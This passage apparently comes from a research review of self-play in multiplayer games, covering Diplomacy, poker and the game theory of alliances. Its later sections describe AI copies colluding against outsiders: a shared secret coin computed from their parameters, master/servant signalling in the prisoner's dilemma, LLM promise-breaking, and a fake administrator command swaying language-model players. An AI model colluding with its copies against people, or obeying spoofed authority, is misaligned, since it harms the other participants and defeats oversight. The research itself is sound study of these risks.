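Another useful experiment would seat SearchBot with six DORAs, each from a different training run, so that the opponents were individually strong but did not share conventions. If SearchBot still scored about 1%, its own weakness would be the likelier explanation. A much higher score would show that the copies' advantage depends on training together. To test the role of support, one could also remove a DORA copy's support orders for other powers and measure how far its score falls.

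### Keeping self-play close to human play

A year after DORA, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, presented Diplodocus, which penalises self-play for departing from human habits. The search gives each player this objective:

average payoff − λ × distance from the human policy

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A large λ keeps play close to the imitation of humans, while a small λ puts more weight on winning. Once the search has settled, the probability of an action is proportional to:

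(human probability) × exp(payoff / λ)

When two actions have the same payoff, this formula gives them the same relative probabilities as in human play, which is useful in kingmaking decisions. Suppose a power's payoff is the same whichever of two neighbours it supports, and humans support the first three times as often as the second. Diplodocus would keep the three-to-one ratio, whereas in ordinary self-play the ratio would depend on chance and the initial weights. The result may still be unfair, since humans can have favourites too.

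The lower λ is, the more payoff outweighs habit. If one action is worth an extra percentage point of the final score, its odds of being chosen over the other rise by a factor of 1.1 at λ = 0.1 and 2.7 at λ = 0.01. At λ = 0.0001, the player almost always chooses the better action. During training, Diplodocus draws λ at random for each player, so it meets opponents that follow human habits to different degrees. It then plays its own games with a low λ.

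In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, each game had one program and six humans. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged scores of 27% and 26%, while a retrained DORA averaged 13%. During training, the version with the higher range of λ remained good at predicting human moves, but DORA's predictions got worse. DORA's method had beaten top humans in the two-player game, so its low score in this tournament supports the convention explanation.

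Three experts who reviewed anonymous games described mistakes that fit this explanation. One said that DORA, as Turkey, repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. Another said it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. But the experts also found plain tactical blunders, so conventions are unlikely to be DORA's only problem against humans.

Two of the three experts thought the version of Diplodocus trained with lower values of λ cooperated well, and the third thought it cooperated poorly. One said it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, which undid some of its earlier signalling. The other version often kept proposing the same alliance to a player who was attacking it. These comments are the tournament's closest equivalent to a record of alliances, and they describe a single copy playing among humans.

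Bakhtin and colleagues kept all players in the tournament anonymous, partly so that the humans would not join forces to eliminate the program. They explain that attacking the program would be a simple way to break the symmetry between the players. Any visible label can do this. Six players who each need a victim can all pick the player marked as a machine, even if nobody has a grudge against it.

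Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, extended human-regularised planning to the full game, in which players negotiate in private messages. It combined a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with a strategic planner and reached human-level play. In a later analysis, Wongkamjan and colleagues attributed Cicero's success mainly to its strategy rather than its skill at communicating (cited in Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025, *Democratizing Diplomacy*).

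### Language models at the table

More recent programs use a language model to choose the orders as well. *DipLLM* (2025) reports better results than Cicero with 1.5% as much training data. Its language model learned to approximate equilibrium play from games that other programs had generated by search. It therefore inherited whatever conventions those programs had, so its results provide little evidence about what language models would learn by playing copies of themselves.

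Duffy and colleagues tested general-purpose language models without training them on Diplomacy. The model under test played France, and six copies of a smaller model, Devstral-Small, played the other powers. The DORA experiments used the same seating arrangement, but here the copies had not trained together. Larger models generally did better. The score added up years survived, centres held and a bonus for winning early, so it was not constant-sum and there is no equal share to compare results with.

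They also used language models to judge whether four of the tested models kept their promises. Depending on the model, 66% to 76% of promises to support another unit went unfulfilled, compared with 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral. The models broke promises to their immediate neighbours more often than promises to other powers. Some of this may be incompetence rather than betrayal, because the judges counted failures to act as broken promises and the models often gave invalid support orders.

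In another of their experiments, six copies of Mistral-Small played every power except Turkey and began as allies who regarded Turkey as an enemy. Other models then played Turkey and had one round of negotiation to improve relations. Lies changed a copy's stated attitude in 11% of attempts, and a fake administrator's command did so in 31%. Such a command could work on each copy in the same way. The experiment recorded stated attitudes, however, and a copy that called Turkey a friend might still have attacked it.

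*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) also focuses on what players say, classifying their messages and relating the tactics to success. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question of who attacks whom. They trained the large language model Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy with messages and studied how its behaviour changed over 25 training rounds.

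Summaries written by another language model suggested that the trained model increasingly focused on Germany and joined alliances against it. In a test with human volunteers, this description raised accuracy at telling early excerpts from late ones by 41 percentage points, and a description of the model dividing the map into spheres of influence raised it by 52 points. But the test had only 277 responses for 18 descriptions, about 15 each. When language models judged a similar description, about directly challenging Germany, the improvement was not statistically significant.

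The reward also makes the results harder to interpret. It consisted mainly of points for gaining centres, with no fixed total, plus a small bonus for each message. The model responded by sending duplicate messages, so more talk of alliances would not necessarily mean more cooperation on the board. Yan and colleagues did not count attacks or supports by power, and geography could also explain a focus on one victim. In the human games used to train DipNet, Austria survived 9% of the time when its neighbour Turkey won, while distant England survived 78% of the time.

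## Why does self-play work in multiplayer poker?

In Diplomacy, an outsider playing against six copies of DORA scored almost nothing, and a single DORA did badly among other programs. The poker program Pluribus also learned only by playing copies of itself, but it beat professionals both as the only copy at the table and when its copies played a lone professional. No known theorem guaranteed this. The best explanation so far is that poker between good players is close to a collection of two-player contests, so players gain little from alliances. Researchers have tested that explanation only on much smaller games.

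### How Pluribus learned

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) presented Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards and bets over four rounds as five shared cards are revealed. "No-limit" means that a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips.

Pluribus started from random play, used no human games and improved by playing against five copies of itself. It learned with a form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). In each training step, the program picks one seat and simulates a hand with the current strategies in all six. It then works out, for each of that seat's decisions, how much better or worse each other action would have done. An action's regret is the running total of these differences over many hands. In the simplest version, the program then chooses actions in proportion to their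 positive regrets. If calling has a regret of 3, raising has 1 and folding is negative, it calls three times in four and raises otherwise.

Each update in Pluribus uses one seat's payoff and changes only that seat's decisions. In this respect, Pluribus is closer to a table with separate entries for each seat than to a network whose weights all seats share. The method does not reward a copy for helping another copy, but it also does not prevent one seat from favouring another when doing so does not lower its own payoff.

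To keep the game manageable, Pluribus treats similar hands alike and considers at most 14 bet sizes at a time. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, which Brown and Sandholm estimate would cost about $144 in cloud computing. This produced a coarse strategy for the whole game, which Pluribus uses mainly in the first betting round. After that, it searches for a better strategy for the hand in progress. The search looks a limited distance ahead and assumes that each remaining player may then continue in any of four ways: with the trained strategy, or with a version of it that folds more, calls more or raises more. This probably makes Pluribus depend less on its opponents playing exactly as its copies do.

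### Five professionals or five copies

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In the first, one copy of Pluribus played against five professionals, drawn each day from a pool of 13. In the second, the professionals Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played alone against five copies of Pluribus. The results below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards.

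| Test | Hands | Pluribus's advantage | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Five copies, one professional (both players) | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |
| Elias alone | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson alone | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |

An advantage of 48 is very high for this game. The standard errors are also large, even though Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method that removes much of the luck of the cards. The first result is 1.9 standard errors above zero, and Ferguson's loss could easily be due to chance.

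Brown and Sandholm write that the copies of Pluribus could not intentionally collude against the human, because Pluribus doesn't adapt to its opponents and doesn't know who they are. This rules out a deliberate plan against the human, but an alliance doesn't require one. For example, a copy could respond to a human's unusual bets in a way that happens to benefit the other copies.

Still, the design gives the copies little opportunity to ally against the human. Pluribus plays a fixed strategy, so what happens in one hand doesn't affect how a copy plays the next, and any alliance would have to form within a hand from a few bets. A fixed tendency to favour one position over another, like the small transfers in three-player Kuhn poker, would mostly cancel out because the positions rotate and the human sits in the favoured one as often as each copy does.

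The second format shows that five copies together win money from a strong professional, but by itself it can't show how much comes from skill and how much from copies making each other's play more effective. Comparing the two formats gives a rough check. Suppose only skill matters and a copy wins an average of d per hand from each human at the table. In the first format, Pluribus wins 5d = 48 from five humans, so d is 9.6. In the second, the lone human loses d to each of five copies and should lose 48 in total, but the actual loss was about 32.

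The professionals therefore lost no more than would be expected from skill alone. But the standard error of the difference is about 29, so the copies could still have helped each other by as much as 40 per hand. The two formats also involved different professionals. A better test would put a copy in the human's seat, have it repeat the human's bets with the same cards, and check whether the other copies' total winnings change when they respond to more familiar play.

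### Multiplayer programs since 2019

Pluribus remains the standard reference for multiplayer poker. *Learning to Play* (2026), an overview of reinforcement learning in games, cites it as the multiplayer result. *SpinGPT* (2025) adds that one top professional finished roughly even against Pluribus, although Brown and Sandholm had warned that luck made the human players' individual results in the first format too uncertain to rank.

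Pluribus was never released, so nobody outside the project can rerun the experiment. In *Team of Rivals*, Shapira, Rom and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network to imitate Pluribus from its published hands. The clone chose the same type of action as the original 84% of the time. In 6,000 games it earned more than any of eight similar clones of human professionals. The researchers then added Havoc, a program that switches between the eight human clones from one decision to the next. Over 4,000 games Havoc won the most, while the Pluribus clone went from winning to losing. Four of the eight human clones earned more than before, despite the stronger competition.

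This shows that a program's results at a six-player table depend on the other players. It doesn't show that Havoc would beat Pluribus, since the clone lacks Pluribus's search. Havoc is also not a further test of self-play, because its component players learned by imitating humans.

Much of the other recent work covers only two players or only part of the game. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) describes a public test in which poker programs play two-player matches against an opponent that learned by self-play over hundreds of millions of hands. In *More Powerful Than Ever*, Pitt (2026) reports that commercial software from the company behind the test now computes first-round strategies for nine-player tournament tables.

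*Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) tests language models at six-player tables and in two-player matches of 100 hands against an older program, Slumbot. In its comparison of models, GPT-5 lost an average of 0.73 big blinds per hand, while the smaller GPT-5-mini won 2.36. These figures are 15 and 49 times Pluribus's advantage over professionals, which suggests that luck with the cards determined much of the ranking.

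### What regret minimization guarantees with three players

CFR makes each player's average regret shrink towards zero, so after enough training, no player could have done noticeably better by using one fixed strategy throughout. In a two-player constant-sum game, this makes the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. With more players, CFR guarantees only that the record of joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

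The difference matters when a developer uses a strategy after training. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, illustrate it with a two-player game that isn't constant-sum. If both choose a, they earn 1 and 0. If both choose b, they earn 0 and 1. If their choices differ, each loses 1. Suppose that during training they chose a together half the time and b together the other half. Each averaged 1/2, and neither would have done better by always choosing a or always choosing b. Each player's average strategy is therefore to choose a or b with equal probability. But once they stop training together, their choices are no longer correlated, and each earns an average of −1/4.

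*Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents* (Abou Risk and Szafron, 2010) reported the first results for CFR in large multiplayer games. It began with two small ones. In three-player Kuhn poker, CFR came close to equilibrium, since no player could gain more than 0.0045 antes per hand by switching strategy. In three-player Leduc poker, which has a second betting round and a shared card, players could still gain 0.11 to 0.13 antes after 100 million training steps.

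They went on to three-player limit hold'em anyway, where bet sizes are fixed. One of their programs classified its hand only as above or below average in each round, yet it outscored the winner of the 2008 computer poker competition. Two others came first and second in the three-player events of the 2009 competition. The organisers ignored matches with two programs from the same team when determining the winners, so neither program could profit from having a teammate at the table.

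In the same experiments, self-play strategies lost heavily to opponents that ignored their cards. Abou Risk and Szafron tested two versions of the 2009 winner, which differed only in length of training, against one opponent that always raised and another that chose between calling and raising at random. The two versions lost 636 and 725 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while folding every hand would have lost only 500. The two opponents shared the winnings almost equally without any common plan. A likely reason for the losses is that copies bet heavily mostly with good cards, so training had given the program little experience of players who bet heavily with any cards. The much coarser program won 734 against the same pair.

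Later work confirms that CFR's success with three players varies from game to game. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) solves the four-card Kuhn game almost exactly in under 2.5 seconds and notes that CFR came close to equilibrium there without any guarantee that it would. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) adds a fifth card. In that game, CFR did very well for several hundred steps and then got significantly worse. A method that directly reduces the players' combined incentive to switch strategies improved more slowly but with almost no setbacks.

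### Vulnerability and games made of pairs

Being close to equilibrium would not be enough to explain Pluribus's results, because an equilibrium strategy can still lose heavily when several opponents change theirs. MacQueen and Wright call the size of this possible loss the strategy's vulnerability. If s is the set of strategies that self-play produced, sᵢ is player i's part of it and uᵢ is player i's average payoff, then:

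vulnerability of player i = uᵢ(s) − min over the others' strategies of uᵢ(sᵢ, the others' strategies)

A player's vulnerability is what it earns among its training partners minus what it earns if it keeps its strategy and the others switch to whatever hurts it most. An equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors has a vulnerability of zero. In the majority vote game, a player that has learned to choose 0 has a vulnerability of 1, because the other two can switch to choosing 1.

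MacQueen and Wright looked for games with more than two players in which this number must be small. They start from games that split into pairs. In such a game, a player picks one strategy and uses it in a separate contest with each opponent, and its payoff is the sum over these contests:

uᵢ = sum over opponents j of uᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Each contest between two players has a fixed total. For example, three people could each show one hand of rock-paper-scissors and settle up with each of the others separately. Someone who shows each hand a third of the time will average zero even if the other two conspire, because they can't do anything together that they couldn't do in their separate contests.

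If a game splits in this way, the correlation problem disappears. The average strategies that CFR and similar methods produce approach a Nash equilibrium even when the players no longer train together. Vulnerability can still be high because an equilibrium of the whole game need not be an equilibrium of each contest. For example, a player may leave a weak opponent alone only because attacking would expose the attacker to another player. A game is subgame stable with constant γ if, at any equilibrium of the whole game, no player could gain more than γ in any single contest by changing its strategy there.

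Few games split exactly. The number δ measures how far a game is from one that does, as the largest error in any player's payoff when the nearest pairwise game takes the real one's place. For n players, MacQueen and Wright prove that:

vulnerability ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ

The first part adds up the losses over the n − 1 contests. An opponent could gain at most γ in its contest by switching, and since the contest has a fixed total, it can cost the player at most γ. The second part allows for the error in the approximation, once for the player's payoff in training and once for its payoff against the new opponents. (Because of this error, γ must also cover approximate equilibria of the pairwise game, where players could still gain up to 2nδ.)

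The theorem covers opponents who choose independently, but the same argument applies to a coordinated team. In the pairwise game, a player's expected payoff depends only on how often each opponent takes each action, so coordination doesn't change it. The error from using the pairwise game in place of the real one is still at most δ for every combination of actions. So when γ and δ are small, a self-play strategy is protected against alliances as well as against unfamiliar individuals.

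The majority vote game is far from such a game. Its players and its two numbers are interchangeable, so in the best pairwise approximation, a pair's payoffs can depend only on whether the two agree. Both members would get the same amount, and because their total is fixed, that amount must be the same whether they agree or disagree. The nearest pairwise game therefore gives every player −1/4 whatever they do, so all the strategic interaction in the majority vote game is among three players at once. The real payoffs are −1, 0 and 1/2, so δ is 3/4. With γ = 0, the bound is 1.5, compared with an actual vulnerability of 1.

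### Two free changes of target

Offense-Defense, a game by MacQueen and Wright, breaks down exactly into two-player games between each pair of players, but one player is still vulnerable to the other two. Players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or one another, while player 0 either relaxes or defends. Attacks on player 0 achieve nothing if it defends, but each attacker takes β from it if it relaxes. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, their attacks cancel out. If only one of them attacks the other, the attacker takes β from the other.

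Suppose player 0 relaxes:

| Targets | Player 0 | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players 1 and 2 attack each other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 attacks player 0, player 2 attacks player 1 | −β | 0 | β |
| Both attack player 0 | −2β | β | β |

The first row is an equilibrium. If player 1 switches to targeting player 0, it gains β from player 0 but loses β to player 2, so its own payoff doesn't change. The switch moves β from player 0 to player 2. If player 2 then also switches to targeting player 0, its payoff stays at β and another β moves from player 0 to player 1. Together, these two acts of kingmaking form an alliance that takes 2β from player 0, although neither act changes the payoff of the player who makes it.

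The bound accounts for this exactly. In its contest with player 0 alone, each attacker could gain β by attacking, so γ = β. The game splits exactly, so δ = 0, and the bound for three players is 2β.

Player 0 could have avoided the danger by defending, which never does worse than relaxing. But at this equilibrium nobody attacks it, so both choices earn 0 and it has no reason to prefer defending. If the copies occasionally attacked player 0 by chance during training, it would learn to defend. How much the copies experiment can therefore affect whether self-play produces a vulnerable strategy.

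### Removing bad moves

A game may also be closer to a pairwise one in practice than its rules suggest, because good players never make some of the moves. MacQueen and Wright show this with a simplified card game called Bad Card. A dealer, whose payoff is always 0, gives one of three players a bad card and the other two good ones. The player with the bad card can fold, which ends the game with no gain or loss, or call. If it calls, each of the others may call or fold. The player with the bad card loses β if either of them calls and wins β if both fold.

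| First good card | Second good card | Payoff to the bad card |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Call | −β |
| Call | Fold | −β |
| Fold | Call | −β |
| Fold | Fold | β |

In a pairwise game, each opponent's choice would add a fixed amount to this payoff. The payoff is −β in both of the first two rows, so the second opponent's choice would make no difference. It is also −β in the third row, so the first opponent's choice would make no difference either. Two folds would then also give −β, but they give β. So the game isn't pairwise, and its approximation error is as large as the stake, β.

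But folding a good card is a mistake. Without that option, only the first row remains and the game splits exactly, so δ falls from β to zero. CFR simplifies the game in the same way during training, because it stops using actions that are always worse than another action.

This gives a second version of the theorem, for a player whose opponents also learned by self-play, perhaps in separate training runs. The game then only has to resemble a pairwise one when the players use strategies that such training produces. The theorem's guarantee no longer holds against opponents who play differently, such as one who folds a good card to give the pot to a friend.

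Removing dominated moves doesn't prevent kingmaking when two actions are equally good for the player choosing but affect the opponents differently, since neither action is a mistake. In poker, though, the effect on opponents may be small, as it is in three-player Kuhn poker.

### Three-player Leduc poker

MacQueen and Wright tested the theory on three-player Leduc poker. The deck has eight cards, two of each of four ranks. Each player antes one chip and gets one private card, and a shared card appears between the two betting rounds. A pair with the shared card beats any unpaired hand, and otherwise the higher card wins.

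MacQueen and Wright trained strategies with CFR+, a faster form of CFR, from slightly different random starting points. Each experiment used 30 separately trained sets of strategies. A second program then fitted a pairwise game to the payoffs, aiming both to match the real results when strategies from different training runs met and to make each two-player contest as stable as possible. They did the experiment 30 times, so they ran CFR+ 900 times in total.

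| Quantity | Average over 30 runs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| δ, error of the pairwise game | 0.009 | 0.006–0.021 |
| γ, possible gain in a single contest | 0.004 | 0.003–0.009 |
| Bound divided by measured vulnerability | 2.51 | 1.89–3.05 |

With the average values, the bound is 2 × 0.004 + 2 × 0.009 = 0.026, and the measured vulnerability was about 0.01 chips per hand, which is tiny compared with the game's bets of 2 and 4 chips. A strategy from one training run lost almost nothing when its opponents came from other runs, unlike DORA in Diplomacy.

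For comparison, MacQueen and Wright applied the same method to a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players win by understanding each other's hints. Separately trained players had learned opposite meanings for the same hint. The vulnerability was about 1, which is the whole prize. The fitted pairwise game had an error of 0.5 and gave every player the same payoff whatever they did, like the best approximation to the majority vote game.

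The Leduc result is limited because it measures vulnerability only against other CFR+ strategies, which were fairly similar. Even the most different pair in each run gave outcome distributions that overlapped by about three-quarters or more. The run with the most varied strategies also had the highest vulnerability. The starting points differed very little, so more varied training might have produced conventions that clash. The experiment also didn't test opponents as odd as the two that ignored their cards in Abou Risk and Szafron's tests.

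MacQueen and Wright's experiments also conflict with Abou Risk and Szafron's finding that CFR stays far from equilibrium in this game. No player could gain more than 0.013 by switching strategies after 1,000 steps of CFR+, or more than 0.017 after 10,000 steps of ordinary CFR, about a tenth of the earlier figures. MacQueen and Wright don't identify the cause. The earlier training may have got worse over its 100 million steps, as CFR did in Ganzfried's five-card game, but differences between the programs could also explain the discrepancy.

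In *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (2025), Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues later found that such success depends on the payoffs. When they changed Leduc's rules slightly so that the players' payoffs no longer had a fixed total, existing regret-minimizing methods no longer came reliably close to equilibrium. They therefore trained a learning method to avoid correlation between the players' strategies. On the standard three-player game, it reached the closest approximation to an equilibrium that they knew of.

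### Does this explain Texas hold'em?

MacQueen and Wright conjecture that self-play works in multiplayer hold'em because good players, whether human or self-taught, stay in a part of the game where γ and δ are small. Nobody has measured either number for hold'em, which is far too large for their method, so this explanation of Pluribus's success remains untested.

Self-play may work in multiplayer poker partly because folding often leaves only two players in a hand. A player who folds loses only what it has already put in the pot, whatever the others do. Once two players are left, their combined payoff is therefore fixed, even if they keep betting, so the rest of the hand is a two-player constant-sum game. When Abou Risk and Szafron had three copies of one program play limit hold'em, a player folded before the first shared cards in 52% to 70% of hands, depending on the program. Shapira and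 colleagues note that at six-player tables, more than three players rarely remain after the first betting round.

The rest of the hand can't be treated as a separate two-player game, though, because the earlier betting determines which two players remain and what cards they are likely to hold. Abou Risk and Szafron tried replacing their programs' play after a fold with strategies trained for two players. This helped their coarse program but made their best one worse. It also worked better when the two-player strategies assumed sensible earlier betting than when they assumed random cards. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) similarly trains on two-player hands and then moves to larger tables.

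The conjecture is less likely to hold in tournament poker. Prizes depend on the order in which players run out of chips, so a player who has folded can still gain when one opponent knocks out another. That gain comes from a contest between two other players, so a sum of the player's own contests can't represent it. Pluribus's tests counted chips won per hand, so they didn't involve this effect.

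## What happens when copies share the table with outsiders?

When an outsider takes a seat, the copies' average is no longer fixed at the equal share, because whatever the outsider loses, the copies gain as a group. Five copies of Pluribus won money from lone professionals, and six copies of DORA held a lone SearchBot to about 1%, but it is unclear in both cases how much of the copies' success came from skill and how much from playing well together. Skill hardly matters in a game with only two choices, so the effect of playing together is easier to see there.

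### A coin that the outsider cannot see

In the majority vote game, a lone dissenter loses 1 and the other two players get 1/2 each. If two copies follow the same fair coin and the outsider can't see it, the outsider disagrees with them half the time whatever it does, so it loses 1/2 per round on average and the copies gain 1/4 each.

If each copy tosses its own coin instead, the advantage disappears. Here are the results when the outsider chooses 0:

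| The copies choose | Probability | Outsider | Both copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Different numbers | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| 1 and 1 | 1/4 | −1 | 1 |

The outsider averages 0, and so does each copy. More generally, if each copy chooses each number half the time and the two copies choose the same number with probability q, the outsider averages 1/2 − q per round, which rises to 1/2 if the copies never match.

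Agreeing helps the copies only if the outsider can't predict their choice. Two copies that always choose 0 agree every time, but the outsider can also choose 0 and lose nothing. If the copies choose by a shared fair coin instead, an outsider that guesses correctly with probability g loses 1 − g per round on average.

Neither copy sacrifices anything by following the coin here. If its partner follows the coin, a copy averages 1/4 by following it too and −1/4 by choosing the opposite number. It also doesn't need to know which of the other players is its partner, whereas in the three-person majority game a copy has to name the right player.

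Instead of a real coin, the copies can use a number computed from their parameters and public information, such as the round number and everybody's earlier moves. Since they run the same calculation on the same inputs, they get the same answer. The outsider sees the same moves but lacks the parameters, which serve as a secret key. The copies lose this advantage if the developer publishes the parameters or if the calculation is simple enough to work out from past rounds.

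A third copy also has the key. It can compute the number and join the other two, so everybody gets 0. Two copies can exclude a third in this game only if they have information it lacks, such as a card only they have seen or a private message.

Many policies choose their actions partly at random, which weakens the coordination. If each copy independently departs from the computed number with probability ε, the outsider's average loss falls from 1/2 to (1 − 2ε)²/2. With ε = 0.1, the loss is 0.32.

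### When would training reward this?

A policy that plays only against copies of itself gains nothing from an unpredictable rule. If all three copies base their choices on the same computed number, they always agree and each scores 0, just as they would if they always chose 0.

Such a rule could still arise by accident. Self-play in this game settles on one number or the other largely by chance. A policy that observes earlier moves might settle on 0 after some sequences and on 1 after others, in a pattern that a newcomer would find hard to predict. The copies would then exclude outsiders even though training had not rewarded this. The pattern would be easier to predict if the network treated similar sequences alike.

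Training games that include an outsider can reward coordination directly. Suppose one copy chooses the computed number with probability 1/2 + a and its partner with probability 1/2 + b, while the outsider can't predict the number. Each copy's average payoff is then ab. The slope of the first copy's payoff with respect to a is b, so it gains by choosing the number more often if its partner already favors it. Copies with shared parameters start with the same bias (a = b), and training strengthens it.

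A copy's own payoff isn't enough to motivate an alliance when helping its partner brings it nothing. This happens in the truel, a three-way duel, when the players are equally accurate. If two copies always fire at the outsider, the outsider wins 4/21 of the time when it shoots first, 2/21 when second and 1/21 when third. The average is 1/9, a third of an equal share. But a copy's choice of target doesn't change its own chances of winning, so it has no reason, based on its own payoff, to spare its partner.

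If training rewards each copy with the sum of both copies' payoffs, its choice of target, which previously made no difference to it, now affects its reward. Hitting the outsider secures the whole prize of 1 for the pair, while hitting the partner leaves the pair with an expected 1/3. The copy therefore does better by hitting the outsider, provided it can tell which opponent is its partner. Pooling payoffs works only if some training games include outsiders, because the pooled payoff is constant when every player is a copy.

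### What can an outsider secure?

Ge and colleagues proved that in some symmetric constant-sum games, no strategy can secure an equal share against every combination of fixed opponents.

One example is the minority game, a rescaled version of Odd One Out. A lone dissenter wins 1 and the other two players lose 1/2 each. If one opponent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the player has to match one of them and loses 1/2 every time. It can only decide which opponent wins, so it is forced to be a kingmaker.

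Two copies could exploit an outsider in this way without any secret. The outsider may know exactly what they will do and still lose 1/2 per round. The copies do need a way to choose differently from each other, such as a seat number.

Ge and colleagues also proved that a player cannot always secure an equal share against opponents that use identical strategies but can adapt freely. In the majority vote game, opponents that know how often the player chooses each number can both pick the one it chooses less often. The player then loses at least 1/2 on average.

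If the opponents all use the same fixed strategy and randomise independently, a player can always secure an equal share by using that strategy too, because everybody then has the same average payoff. This theorem doesn't apply to copies that follow a shared coin, even if their policy is fixed, because their choices aren't independent. Each copy chooses 0 half the time, but an outsider that does the same still loses 1/2 per round.

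When the opponents do randomise independently, a player doesn't need to know their strategy in advance. Ge and colleagues recommend Hedge, a learning method that gives more weight to actions that would have done better in past rounds. Against fixed opponents, the player's average shortfall over T rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. If the opponents keep changing but stay identical, the player can repeat what one of them did in the previous round. The player's average loss is at most (V + 1)/T, where V measures how much the changes in the opponents' strategy alter the player's payoffs over the T rounds.

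Differences between opponents also matter less when a platform draws them at random from a large pool. With n seats, N players in the pool and payoffs between −1 and 1, a player's average payoff is within 2(n − 2)²/N of what it would be if every opponent used the pool's average strategy. For six seats and 10,000 players, this bound is 0.0032. Random seating would also rarely put two copies at the same table unless copies made up much of the pool.

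Ge and colleagues tested self-play in the majority vote game against two opponents that each chose the second number 51% of the time. Against them, choosing the second number gains about 0.01 per game and choosing the first loses about 0.01. The Hedge algorithm, which learned by playing these opponents, settled on the second number in all 100 runs, while self-play from scratch, which never observes the opponents, settled on the first in 52 of 100.

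The choice of strategy mattered much more in their second game, where 30 players choose A, B or C. If more than a fifth of them choose A, then B beats A and A beats C. Otherwise, C beats B and B beats A. The opponents chose B 60% of the time and A almost all the rest of the time. Self-play always settled on C, which is an equilibrium when everybody plays it, but it lost 12.67 per game against these opponents. Hedge settled on B and gained 1.00.

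The opponents in both tests were fixed and randomised independently, so they couldn't have colluded. So, as in Diplomacy, a lone outsider's low score doesn't by itself show an alliance.

### Programs that recognise each other by their moves

In 2004 a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs in a tournament of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet for many rounds. The programs opened with a coded sequence of five to ten moves. When two recognised each other, one cooperated for the rest of the match while the other defected. They kept defecting against any other opponent. Southampton programs took the first three places, and many of the programs that had cooperated to help them finished near the bottom.

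With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A program that cooperates while its partner defects therefore lowers the pair's combined score from 6 to 5 per round to raise its partner's rank. The total number of points can vary, but the places in the ranking are fixed, so a program can move up only if another moves down. If only first place counts, a program with no chance of winning loses nothing by giving its points away, and it can help decide who wins.

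The Southampton team designed this behaviour, whereas Goodman (2018), in *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels*, tested whether programs could learn it. Two separate Q-learners joined a tournament with five simple strategies, such as always defecting or tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's last move. Each player met every other player once and could not see who its opponent was. The player with the highest score received everybody's points, and if it was one of the learners, the two shared the prize. The size of the prize varied with how much the players cooperated, but only one player could win it.

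The learners took on two roles, which Goodman calls master and servant. The master opened by defecting and then cooperated once. No other player in the tournament opened this way, so the servant could identify the master and cooperated with it even when it went back to defecting. Against the other players, the servant defected often enough to keep them from winning.

The servant needed to know whom its sacrifice was helping, but the master didn't need to recognize the servant, because it played the same way against the servant as against a player that forgave a single defection. The master's opening couldn't distinguish the servant from that player or from one that always cooperated.

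Learners from separate training runs could also collude in most cases, although they had never played each other. Every winning pair had the same roles and opening moves, apparently because the reverse arrangement would have done worse against the other five players. Two players can therefore recognise each other's signals without sharing parameters. An outsider could presumably also get the servant's help by opening with the master's two moves.

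Goodman's learners were trained on a pooled reward, so their favouritism is expected, and the experiment doesn't show that programs rewarded separately would make such sacrifices. The learners didn't need a communication channel, since the first two moves of a match were enough.

### Do language models recognise their copies?

Copies of a language model can coordinate without recognising each other at all. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave 16 models and a group of people open questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some had to match another player's answer and others had to give a different one. The table compares people with pairs of copies of the same model:

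| Reward | Same answer, two people | Same answer, two copies |
|---|---|---|
| For matching | 31% | 72% |
| For differing | 3.5% | 27% |

Copies were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Telling the models that the other player was an identical copy changed their written reasoning but had little average effect on the results. Their success at matching therefore seems to come mostly from thinking alike rather than from knowing who the other player is.

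Copies need more than matching answers in the majority vote game, because an outsider may guess the same obvious answer. Pairs of different models showed a weaker version of the copies' pattern, so another language model might often guess the copies' answer. In the minority game, where two copies need to differ, their similarity would hurt them. Ballestero and colleagues found that more randomness in the models' output made copies better at differing but worse at matching.

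Copies that don't recognise each other by their behaviour may still respond to a label. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) formed groups of 9 to 25 players from several copies each of three to five models. The groups had to elect a leader in one game and vote members out until only a few remained in the other. Each group succeeded or failed together, so no player gained by favouring copies of its own model.

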